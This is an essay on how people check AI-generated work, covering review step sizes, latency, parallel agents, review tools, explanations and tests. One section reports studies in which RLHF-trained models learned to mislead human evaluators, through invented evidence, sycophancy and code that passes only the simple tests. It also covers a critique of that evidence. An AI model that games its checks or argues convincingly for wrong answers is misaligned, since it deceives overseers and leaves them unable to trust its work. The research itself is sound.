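A model's explanation of its answer might give the person the understanding needed to check it. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Justified or Just Convincing?* with 19 undergraduates and 40 competition-style maths problems. Each student judged whether 16 model answers were correct, eight with the model's written justification and eight without. They were right 80.9% of the time with the justification and 83.6% without it. The difference, about four judgements in 152, could easily be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the justifications helped.

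Zhu and colleagues suggest that the students could assess the answers independently, so the justifications added little. Language models acting as judges seemed to gain much more. When they had to give an immediate verdict, they were right 55.0% of the time from the answer alone and 84.8% with the justification. The first figure is low partly because the researchers had selected problems on which about half of these quick verdicts were wrong. When the models could reason before judging, they reached 85.0% without any justification, so reading the explanation had helped them about as much as working on the problem. An explanation may still save a human checker time, which accuracy figures don't measure.

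### When training rewards looking right

A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* pointed out that asking AI for research that a human reviewer finds promising also selects for research that fools the reviewer. Developers select in a similar way when they train language models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually train a reward model to predict the ratings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, the language model can score higher by sounding right.

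Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small, now very old models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one built from human judgements of such arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

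They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after this training, without telling them which was which, on 250 questions for each task. The 35 readers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The 10 student programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it. Participants earned more for correct judgements.

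| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses the result, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points in the Chatbot Arena case. With the task-specific ratings, the readers ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

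The checkers put in at least as much effort after the model was trained, but its outputs had changed. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and student programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might defend one option and end by choosing the other. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and were harder to read, so students relied more on tests. These programs often passed all three to five tests that a student wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's version passed 58.3% but often failed the first test a student wrote.

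These results need a large qualification. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and reran part of the experiment. They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story, and a model trained under these conditions can only learn to sound right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a tight limit on answer length may have encouraged dense code.

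When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes, training on the Chatbot Arena signal raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the score no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the original pattern did not return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human approval can create incentives to mislead, and doubt only how far this experiment shows that happening in ordinary practice. A narrower finding still holds, which is that evaluators who tried hard under a time limit approved many more wrong outputs from models that had learned to get high scores from a poor judge.

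Later work points the same way, though it has its own weaknesses. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the training also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a mechanism by which training can also make models more likely to accept false premises. If raters prefer answers that agree with what the user has said, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training against it can strengthen this tendency. A checker is likely to overlook the resulting errors because she holds the false premise herself.

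Zhu and colleagues followed two open models through training. One model's accuracy on school arithmetic rose by 56 percentage points overall, but the stage that trains on people's preferences made its errors harder to catch. Among wrong answers that a judge had accepted without seeing the justification, reading the justification exposed 71.7% before that stage and 60.2% after it. In a comparison of seven models, the more accurate ones also tended to give justifications that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong. The judges in both comparisons were language models, so the effect on people is less certain. The results may also simply reflect that better models fail mainly on harder problems, where anyone's mistakes are harder to see.

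Rewriting the justifications in a clearer or simpler style did not reliably help, but adding outside information did, for example when a stronger model fact-checked each claim and the rewritten text flagged the doubtful ones. This fits Wen and colleagues' programming result, in which students checked the model with the same kind of simple tests it had trained on. In their pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and tried no complicated inputs. A programmer who suspects that a model has learned to pass the obvious tests would do better to test an unusual case next, such as a guest who arrives and leaves on the same day.

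## How much work to allow between checks, and what waiting costs

The hotel programmer can ask a model for one small change at a time or for a whole new booking system. If she asks for tiny changes, she spends most of the day writing requests and waiting for answers, but she will probably find a fault in each huge one and have to send it back.

### The best step size

Suppose a step has *k* small units, such as single rules on the booking form, and the model gets each unit wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. (*k* no longer stands for the number of minutes she needs to find a fault.) Each cycle has a fixed overhead of *o* minutes for writing the request, waiting and getting back into the work. She then takes *v* minutes to check each unit, and if she finds any error, the model redoes the whole step.

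One cycle takes *o* + *kv* minutes and passes with probability (1 − *e*)ᵏ, so she needs 1/(1 − *e*)ᵏ cycles on average. Multiplying the two and dividing by *k* gives the time per accepted unit:

(*o*/*k* + *v*) / (1 − *e*)ᵏ

Longer steps spread the overhead over more units, but they also make it more likely that she has to redo the whole step. If *o* = 4, *v* = 1 and *e* = 5%, working one unit at a time takes her 5.26 minutes per unit. Steps of seven units, the best size, take 2.25 minutes per unit. Steps of 20 units take 3.35 minutes per unit, because only 36% of them pass and she needs nearly three attempts on average. A job of 60 units would take about five and a quarter hours in one-unit steps, two and a quarter hours in seven-unit steps, and three hours and 20 minutes in 20-unit steps.

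She doesn't have to hit seven exactly, since any size from four to 12 costs at most 10% more. Calculus gives the best size as

*k* = (√(*o*² + 4*vo*/λ) − *o*) / 2*v*, where λ = −ln(1 − *e*)

When errors are rare, the best step is a little under √(*o*/*ve*), so the error rate has to fall to about a quarter of its original value for the best step to double.

| Errors per unit | Overhead | Best step | Minutes per accepted unit |
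|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 minutes | 7 units | 2.25 |
| 1% | 4 minutes | 18 units | 1.46 |
| 5% | 1 minute | 4 units | 1.53 |
| 1% | 1 minute | 9 or 10 units | 1.22 |

The best step length therefore increases as models improve and decreases as cycles get quicker. The programmer gets most of the benefit of a better model without changing the length of her steps. If errors fall from 5% to 1% and she stays at seven units, her time drops from 2.25 to 1.69 minutes per unit. Moving to 18 units saves only another 0.22 minutes per unit.

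The rule that one error ruins the whole step is too strict for some faults. If she can repair a faulty unit by itself in *r* minutes, the time per unit becomes *o*/*k* + *v* + *er*, which keeps falling as steps get longer, so there is no longer a best size. With ten-minute repairs, a 20-unit step takes 1.7 minutes per unit instead of 3.35. She can fix a wrong label on a button in place, but a wrong assumption about how the site stores dates spoils everything the model builds on it.

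Checking time favors smaller steps if it grows faster than step size. Units can conflict with one another, so each added unit might add three seconds of checking for every other unit in the step. Under the redo rule, the best step then shrinks from seven units to five. With quick repairs, there is again a best size, about nine units.

### Large changes in code review

The formula also assumes that the programmer catches every error, however long the step. Studies of code review, in which programmers check one another's changes, suggest that people do worse when the changes are large.

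*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) collects several findings on change size and review effectiveness. Dos Santos and Nunes found that larger changes did worse on every measure of review effectiveness they used, and Baum and colleagues also found reviewers more effective on smaller changes. In another survey, a developer said that beyond 50 lines, "my brain doesn't have the capacity" for a good review. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites Bosu and colleagues' finding that the share of useful comments falls as a change touches more files.

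*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), the largest of these studies, complicates the advice to keep changes small. It examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 GitHub projects, all of which changed more than one file. With each additional file, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%, so ten more files would cut those odds by roughly 60%. Some of this drop is dilution, since the same number of comments spread over more files leaves more files without one. Large changes may also contain many trivial edits.

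Rahman and colleagues then looked at whether later bug fixes touched the same files. The rate of such fixes was lowest for pull requests of around ten files and higher for both very large and very small ones. The researchers suggest that a very small change may not give the reviewer enough context to judge it. Another possibility is that programmers make tiny changes to code that was already giving trouble. The measure is crude, because more than half of all files counted as having a hidden bug, and many of those bugs were probably ones that no reviewer of the original change could have seen.

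Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, so a programmer can't take a large number of comments as proof of a good review. Files later in the list also needed fixes more often, with rates of 56.7% for the first file and 61.5% for the thirtieth. This small difference agrees with an earlier experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, in which 106 reviewers were 64% more likely to find a bug when it was in the first file than when the same bug was in the last. Someone who checks a 20-unit step from top to bottom probably gives the final units less attention than the formula assumes.

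If a colleague does the checking, the overhead includes the wait for that colleague. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) reviews mixed findings on whether smaller changes shorten that wait. One study of GitHub found that shorter pull requests got faster reviews. Another, of 97,463 pull requests, could not establish that adding lines made them take longer to close.

### What a few seconds cost

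A slow response can take up more of a user's time than the wait itself. In a brochure for IBM, Doherty and Thadhani (1982) reported that a programmer entered about 180 commands an hour when the computer took three seconds to respond, and 371 when it took 0.3 seconds. They were arguing against the view, held by designers of computer systems in the 1970s, that a response time of up to two seconds did no harm because the user was thinking about the next command anyway.

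The faster computer saved only 2.7 seconds per command, but the whole cycle shortened by 10.3 seconds because the users' own pause between commands also fell, from 17 seconds to 9.4. Doherty and Thadhani argue that people hold a short sequence of planned actions in memory, and that a delay disrupts it, so they have to work out again what they were about to do.

IBM had a commercial interest in promoting faster response times because it sold processors, and entering more commands an hour does not necessarily mean finishing more work. The brochure's best evidence on output comes from an IBM site in Portsmouth, England, where the computer's response time for one project team fell from 2.3 seconds to 0.84. Measured by the number of functions in the programs they wrote, the team's programmers produced 58% more per month than the average programmer on a similar project six months earlier. Testers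 also logged fewer than half as many problems for the same amount of function. However, the programmers had also been given individual terminals, and no second team did the same work at the old speed for comparison.

Designers today often quote three limits on response time popularised by the usability expert Jakob Nielsen. A response within 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within a second leaves the user's train of thought intact, and after ten seconds attention drifts. Nielsen (2025), in *Slow AI*, still holds that each response in a back-and-forth with a computer must come in under ten seconds. Gilles Dubuc, an engineer at the Wikimedia Foundation, followed the citations and found no experiment behind the limits. Dubuc (2018) explains in *Magic numbers* that Nielsen took some of them from a 1968 essay by Robert Miller of IBM, which reported no data either, so the limits are best treated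 as rules of thumb.

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 online participants to a chat assistant that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to begin its answer. Each participant did three short tasks, such as writing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend. The delay made no clear difference to how people used the assistant. But participants who waited two seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did, although the same language model wrote them all. Many participants took a longer pause as a sign of deliberation.

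A 20-second wait therefore does not always ruin a session, though the participants had little else to do and did not have to keep the structure of a program in mind. The ratings also suggest that people checking output may trust a slow answer more than they should.

Companies that sell coding tools make much stronger claims about speed. Cognition (2025), which makes the coding agent Devin and the code editor Windsurf, claims that a 20-second wait "breaks your flow". In October 2025 it released SWE-1.5, a coding model that produces up to 950 tokens (word fragments) a second, 13 times as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5. That month it also introduced two models that only search code for the passages an agent needs, a job that often took more than 60% of the agent's first turn. One runs at over 2,800 tokens a second. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) reports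 that an agent that delegated its searching to these models completed as many difficult coding tasks as before in much less time. All these figures come from Cognition, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used for comparison.

Faster output shortens the overhead but not the check. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Cutting the overhead still saves time. If a fast model cuts it from four minutes to one, the programmer's best time falls from 2.25 to 1.53 minutes per unit. Even if the fast model is wrong twice as often, her best time is 1.83 minutes per unit, with a check after every three units.

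That comparison again assumes that she catches every error. When drafts contain more errors, she will usually miss more of them, so a faster, less reliable model suits work that she can check well. Cognition faced the same tradeoff when it built a bug-finding tool. It reports that the leading models that were good enough were too slow and expensive to run on demand in the editor, so it trained a smaller one.

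### Waits of several minutes

People who work with coding agents usually wait longer than ten seconds. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that the median turn in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Watching the screen for that long is tedious, and the wait is barely long enough to start another task.

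Pan and colleagues argue that the worst wait is too long to hold the user's attention but too short for her to hand off the task and do other work. They call this range the "Semi-Async Valley of Death". They estimate that the chance of breaking her concentration grows by 10% with every second, which would double it about every seven seconds. They call the estimate rough and publish no data to support it.

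A simple calculation shows why the idea is plausible. Suppose the programmer loses five minutes in total by switching to another task and back. In a 20-second wait, she stays put and loses 20 seconds. In a four-minute wait, she loses four minutes if she stays and five if she switches. In a 40-minute run, she switches, loses five minutes, and gets 35 minutes of other work done. The four-minute and 40-minute runs thus add about the same overhead, but the longer one may return ten times as many units, which would cut the overhead per unit to about a tenth.

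A person can only decide well whether to stay or leave if she knows how long the wait will be. If she expects ten minutes and leaves for that long, but the agent stops after one minute to ask a question, it sits idle for nine. If she expects 20 seconds and stays, she may spend five minutes watching. An estimate of the remaining time therefore saves time even when it doesn't make the agent faster.

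Developers in METR's first trial spent only about 4% of their time waiting for AI, close to the share that Mozannar and colleagues had found with early Copilot. Experiences in the trial varied widely. Becker and colleagues quote one developer who never waited more than about 20 seconds and another whose larger restructuring jobs took the model a couple of minutes. A third used Twitter while he waited. Measured waiting time doesn't include the time he needed afterwards to remember what he had asked for.

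Nielsen counts the difficulty of returning to a task after a long wait among the serious problems with agents that run for hours. He writes that decades of research show that resuming an interrupted task takes time and leads to more errors, but he cites none of it. He describes using OpenAI's Deep Research, which takes up to half an hour to write a report. When he came back to a finished report after a day of other work, he sometimes struggled to recall what he had wanted from it. He recommends that the software remind returning users what they asked for, which approach it took and what it produced.

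Coding agents also do worse when they switch between tasks. *Switch-SWE* (2026) compared agents that worked on a programming task without interruption with agents that left it unfinished to work on another and then returned. Across 200 tasks and seven combinations of model and agent, switching lowered the share of tasks solved by 11.5% on average, even though the code written before the switch was still there. Giving one agent explicit notes on the state of each task recovered part of the loss. A programmer who interrupts her agent with a different request may therefore lose track of her own work and also make the agent less likely to solve the original task.

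### Running several agents at once

While they wait for one agent, many programmers now start another. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft Research, who estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time running several sessions at once, nearly as much as with a single session. Eight usually ran three. Most started doing this to avoid sitting idle. One participant who ran five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

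Extra agents stop helping once the person is fully occupied. Suppose an agent works for 12 minutes and then needs six minutes of the programmer's attention. She finishes a step every 18 minutes with one agent and every six minutes with three, which leave her no time waiting. A fourth only adds to the queue, because she still needs six minutes for each step. If moving between agents adds two minutes to each check, three agents give her a step every eight minutes, so she works 2.25 times as fast as with one agent instead of three times. Long and colleagues cite a report of a similar gain, in which four agents finished projects in half the time of one-at-a-time work.

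Interviewees said they lost the extra minutes by overlooking agents that had stalled or needed an answer, forgetting which window belonged to which task, and having trouble resuming a task after an interruption. They also had to divide the work so that two agents would not edit the same files.

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to reduce these problems. It helps the user plan the dependencies between tasks, keeps a log of each session and shows on one screen which agents need attention. In a trial, 16 developers did matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it. They completed tasks at a 63% higher rate with the tool and supervised an average of one more agent at the busiest moment. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

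The trial measured the value of the display. It did not compare three agents working in parallel with a single agent, so the 63% doesn't show whether three are better than one. The result does suggest that coordination took up much of the developers' time. Better coordination reduces that time, but the developers still had to judge each result.

### The case for small supervised steps

Karpathy's 2025 advice to keep the model "on the leash" fits the formula when errors are common and the cycle is quick. With an overhead of one minute and a 5% error rate, the best step is four units. A programmer who stays with the task also spends no time getting back into it, which helps keep her overhead low.

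Small steps also help a person discover early what she should have asked for. The formula leaves out this advantage because it treats every attempt alike. The hotel programmer remembered the day rooms when she saw six lines of code. If the model had written 60 rules before she looked, several of them might have relied on the mistake, and she would have been less likely to notice it.

Anthropic's study suggests this happens often. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or correct something, and in 5% they changed the requirements midway. A user who approves a plan and then leaves can't do either until the end.

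Even Karpathy's account of his move to agents partly supports close supervision. In October 2025 he said that agents "just don't work", but by December he was delegating 80% of his coding to them. In a post the following month, he still warned that they made subtle conceptual mistakes like "sloppy junior developers", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. They worked from wrong assumptions, failed to ask for clarification and overcomplicated their solutions. A wrong assumption early in a long run can spoil everything after it, in which case local repair doesn't help.

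Addy Osmani adds in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* that Karpathy's shift may apply more to new or personal projects than to existing software. Old code contains many unwritten rules, like the one about the day rooms, so a programmer working on it has good reason to take smaller steps than someone starting a new project.

### The case for long delegated runs

Someone who delegates a long run can check it twice, once when the agent has a plan and again when it has a result. A plan is short, and a misunderstanding is easiest to correct before any work depends on it. If the hotel programmer's agent had first written that the form would require the departure date to be later than the arrival date, she might have thought of the day rooms at once.

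Plan approval changes two terms in the formula, the overhead and the error rate. If reading and correcting the plan takes three minutes and prevents half of the errors, the overhead rises from four minutes to seven, and the error rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. A 20-unit step then takes 2.24 minutes per unit instead of 3.35, about the same as the best small step without a plan. The best step size with a plan is 13 or 14 units, at 2.14 minutes per unit. If the plan is too vague to reveal any errors, she loses the three minutes.

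Nielsen proposes that software present a "run contract" before a long job, stating how long the run should take, the most it may cost, what counts as finished and what the system will not do. In his example, a marketing team asks for 1,500 versions of a newsletter and receives an estimate of six to ten hours and a spending limit of $220. The team cuts the order to 600 versions and the limit to $150, and asks to see samples partway through. Under the contract, the system also may not email drafts to customers.

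He also thinks the system should usually start without waiting for approval, because the user may have turned to something else while it was drawing up the contract. It would wait only before actions it cannot undo. This saves time if the plan is sound, but if it isn't, the user finds a half-finished run and may be less willing to reject the plan than she would have been at the start.

For runs that last hours, Nielsen recommends dividing the work into units of five to 15 minutes and saving the state after each one, so that a failure near the end does not destroy the earlier work. This brings a long run closer to the case where repairs take little work and increasing the step size keeps helping. Saved states help most when the user can tell where the trouble began.

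Whether long runs save time depends largely on whether the programmer can check the finished work faster than its parts. Approving a plan first isn't enough on its own. Take the job of 60 units with a good model, which gets 1% of them wrong. In steps of ten units with one minute of overhead, the programmer needs about 73 minutes. If she delegates the whole job with an approved plan, which halves the errors and brings the overhead to seven minutes, she needs about 90 minutes if she still spends a minute checking each unit. If she can instead judge the finished site by using it and running tests, at 20 seconds per unit, she needs only about 36 minutes.

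Claude Code users delegate more as they gain experience. By default the program asks permission for each action, but a user can turn on automatic approval for everything. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

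Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was more sceptical, concluding from the same numbers that these users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and nobody can tell from the data whether they were watching. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning than those who gave up on it.

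The agent can also stop and consult the user. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the stops Claude initiated, it offered the user a choice between approaches, which works like a second plan approval mid-run. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may be unnecessary and that Claude may fail to ask at the moments that matter.

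Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, because it says they add friction without necessarily making anything safer. It sells the agent, Claude, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its figures for its own staff are still encouraging. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks, as rated by Claude itself, doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

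Long runs were still unusual when Anthropic collected its data. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The median hardly changed, and most people still worked in turns of under a minute. But when a person lets several turns pass without looking at the results, much more work goes unchecked than the length of one turn suggests.

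*Programming is Becoming Unrecognizable* (gu-log, 2026) reproduces Karpathy's February 2026 example of a much longer step. In one request, he asked an agent to log in to a machine, install a model that analyses video, build a web page for it, test everything and write him a report. The agent worked for about 30 minutes, looked up solutions to the problems it met and finished without his help. He said this would have been a weekend project three months earlier.

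The job suited delegation because he was building something new, for himself, and could test it by opening the page and giving it a video. But the agent had also set up the keys that control access to the machine, and that test would not have shown whether the agent had done so safely.

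## Tools and displays that help a person check

A tool can shorten a check by showing a person the same evidence more clearly or by showing her less of it. Only the clearer display leaves her as likely to catch an error as she was before.

The hotel programmer's six-minute check caught 60% of bad drafts. When each missed error added two hours, she needed 28.8 minutes per change on average, compared with 30 by hand. If a better display lets her do the same check in three minutes, her average falls to 25.8 minutes. If she instead stops the original check after three minutes, she catches only about 37% of bad drafts (assuming, as before, that the chance of a fault remaining unfound shrinks exponentially with checking time), and her average rises to 32.1 minutes, longer than writing the change by hand.

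Some proposals would speed up review by having people look at less. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) suggests that a model review every change and that a person, the "Review Responsible", decide which ones also need human review. If she relies mainly on the model's review to decide, people may never see a fault that the model missed.

### Change views and previews

A red-and-green diff saves the programmer from comparing two versions of a file by eye, but it leaves out most of the unchanged code. Suppose a model changes a shared function so that it returns the departure date as text, and updates the booking form to match. The diff shows both edits, which are consistent with each other. The invoice page uses the same function and will now fail, but it does not appear in the diff because the model didn't edit it. The programmer still has to think about which other code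 depends on the change and what is missing from it.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the presentation of a code change, as well as its size, affected how hard reviewers had to work and how many defects they found. In an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, reviewers were more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. A tool that put the riskiest files first could therefore help without hiding anything, provided it could identify them.

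A preview runs the new version so the programmer can see what it does. If the booking form has a calendar that greys out invalid dates, she can pick 14 June as the arrival date and see that it is grey as a departure date. Seeing this might have reminded her of the day rooms sooner than reading six lines of code did. If the form has only two text boxes, the preview shows results only for the dates she tries, so she has to think of entering the same date twice.

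### Sources linked to claims

A link from a claim to its source saves the reader a search, but she still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, whether the source is reliable and whether it leaves out anything important.

A link to supporting text helps a person check some claims more than others. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, compare two answers that come with highlighted text. In one, a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted article that gives his birthplace. The reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. In the other, a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlights is more likely to accept the wrong answer than one who reads the whole review.

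The clinician's drafted reply could fail in the same way. If the draft gives last year's dose and links to last year's prescription, the link shows only that the dose was once correct. To find the error, she needs to see that a newer prescription exists. Fok and Weld describe a similar problem with a maze that has three exits. A drawn path to one exit shows that the route works, but to check that this exit is the nearest, a person needs the shortest path to each of the three. A dated list of every prescription for that drug would give the clinician the equivalent information, and might take her only a few seconds longer to read than the linked prescription.

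### Highlighting uncertain passages

Some tools mark the passages most likely to be wrong, much as a spell-checker underlines words. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, so a tool can treat low probability as a sign of uncertainty and highlight those tokens. But an improbable token may be correct. When the model names a new variable, for example, dozens of names would work equally well, so each has a low probability. The tool can also miss mistakes, because the model can give a wrong token a high probability.

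Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested highlighting with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each did three short Python tasks, starting from faulty code written by Codex, OpenAI's early coding model. The code had no highlights in one task, highlights on tokens that Codex had assigned a low probability in another, and highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to change in the third. To find the tokens likely to be changed, the researchers had other programmers correct the same code and selected whatever at least four out of six had edited. They randomised the order of the tasks and the pairing of tasks with highlights.

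| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a 10-minute limit | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Share of tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Rated usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no measurable benefit. One participant saw so many of these highlights that they began to ignore them as noise. Highlighting likely edits made programmers clearly faster than highlighting improbable tokens did, but the evidence that it made them faster than no highlighting was weaker (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid some of the speed gain, since 70% of participants ran out of time in each of the other two conditions, compared with 44% when likely edits were highlighted.

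The method would probably work less well on a new draft than it did here. The researchers knew which tokens to highlight because people had already corrected the same programs, which wouldn't be true of a new draft. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general predictor on records of programmers' edits, but its highlights would presumably be less accurate.

A highlight also shows only where to look, and several participants did not know whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite the whole line. In a task to convert a number to base 7, the likely-edit highlight fell on a stray zero. Deleting it made every test pass but left the program wrong in one case that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine people with that highlight stopped there, as did three of the ten with improbable tokens highlighted and two of the 11 with no highlights. The likely-edit highlight did not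 clearly make the mistake more common, but people who made it with that highlight submitted their code sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes compared with 7.5 for those without highlights. With so few people, this is only weak evidence of overreliance.

The programmer still has to diagnose each marked passage and decide how carefully to read the rest. If she reads only the marked passages, she is again looking at less evidence. No tool can highlight a rule that the model left out, such as the one about day rooms.

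### Explanations

Most experiments have not found that people notice when a model's explanation is bad and reject its answer, as researchers long hoped they would. In some of these experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer. Most explanations in these experiments described how the model reached its answer, for instance by listing the facts that influenced it most. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists his age as the main reason, a judge learns what influenced the prediction but still can't tell whether it is right.

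To support their argument, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies and looked for cases in which a person and a model together did better than either did alone. This happened in all five results where the explanations let people verify the model's answer. It happened in only three of the other 24, and in those studies the person and model together also did better when the person saw just the model's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they presumably already knew the results.

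They also show with a calculation that a person can benefit even from a poor model. Suppose the model is right 10% of the time, and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If the explanations let her recognise every correct answer, she accepts those and works out the rest herself, so she is right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time. Someone who is right 50% of the time alone would reach 55%.

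*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea more directly, in five experiments with 731 online participants that varied how much work checking took. Participants were asked which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong for one maze in five. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and the path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

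In small mazes (10 × 10 squares), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often with the path as without it, probably because they could easily solve the maze themselves. In large mazes (50 × 50), the path reduced overreliance. The researchers expected it to help in medium-sized mazes too, but found no clear effect. When they gave the path in words (such as "left, up, right"), it helped no more than giving no explanation, since participants had to trace each step on the maze. When they coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced overreliance.

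Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of accepting the answer unchecked. They have little reason to check an explanation if doing so takes as long as the task itself. This could be why written justifications did not help the students in Zhu and colleagues' maths experiment.

A language model's explanations are harder to check than these paths. Whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall. A real model can argue fluently for a wrong answer, as the trained models in Wen and colleagues' reading task did, and a reader has to follow the argument word by word, as with the written directions. Even an obvious flaw shows only that the answer is wrong, so a person who sees the path cross a wall still has to solve the maze.

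### Tests, type checks and proofs

A programmer can also have software do part of the checking. A *test* runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A *type check* examines the code without running it and confirms that each part receives the kind of value it needs. This would have caught the error in the invoice page, which expected a date and got text. A *formal proof* establishes that a statement about the program holds for every possible input, and software called a proof checker verifies each step. The programmer can safely skip checking whatever these tools cover, but she has to know what they cover.

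Suppose the hotel lets guests cancel for free until 48 hours before arrival, and she asks an agent to add this rule to the site. She means 48 hours before check-in, which is at 3 p.m. The agent takes "arrival" to mean midnight at the start of the arrival date. It writes the code and adds three tests for a guest due on a Friday.

| When the guest cancels | Result the test expects | Result the code gives | Result the hotel wants |
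|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, noon | No fee | No fee | No fee |
| Wednesday, as the day begins | No fee | No fee | No fee |
| Thursday, noon | Fee | Fee | Fee |

All three tests pass, and the hotel would agree with every expected result. But a guest who cancels at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, 53 hours before check-in, has to pay a fee she does not owe, because the code counts only 38 hours.

A type check would not help, since midnight on Friday is a valid time. The agent could prove that the code charges exactly those guests who cancel less than 48 hours before arrival. The proof would be valid and would cover every possible booking instead of three, but "arrival" in the statement would still mean midnight.

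The computer can confirm that the code passes the tests and that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone who knows the hotel's rule has to confirm that the tests and the statement express it. The hotel's manager may be a better judge of the tests than the programmer, and he doesn't need to read code if the tool presents each test as a plain sentence. Someone also has to read the formal statement and every definition it relies on, because the mistake is in the definition of arrival. The statement and definitions are usually much shorter than the program and the proof together.

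The programmer also has to judge whether the tests cover enough. One way is to break the code on purpose and see whether a test fails. If she changes the limit from 48 hours to 24, all three tests still pass, so they would not catch a limit that was too short. She asks the agent for a test that would catch this, and it adds one in which a guest due on Friday cancels at 10 a.m. on Wednesday and pays the fee. The manager reads that sentence and objects.

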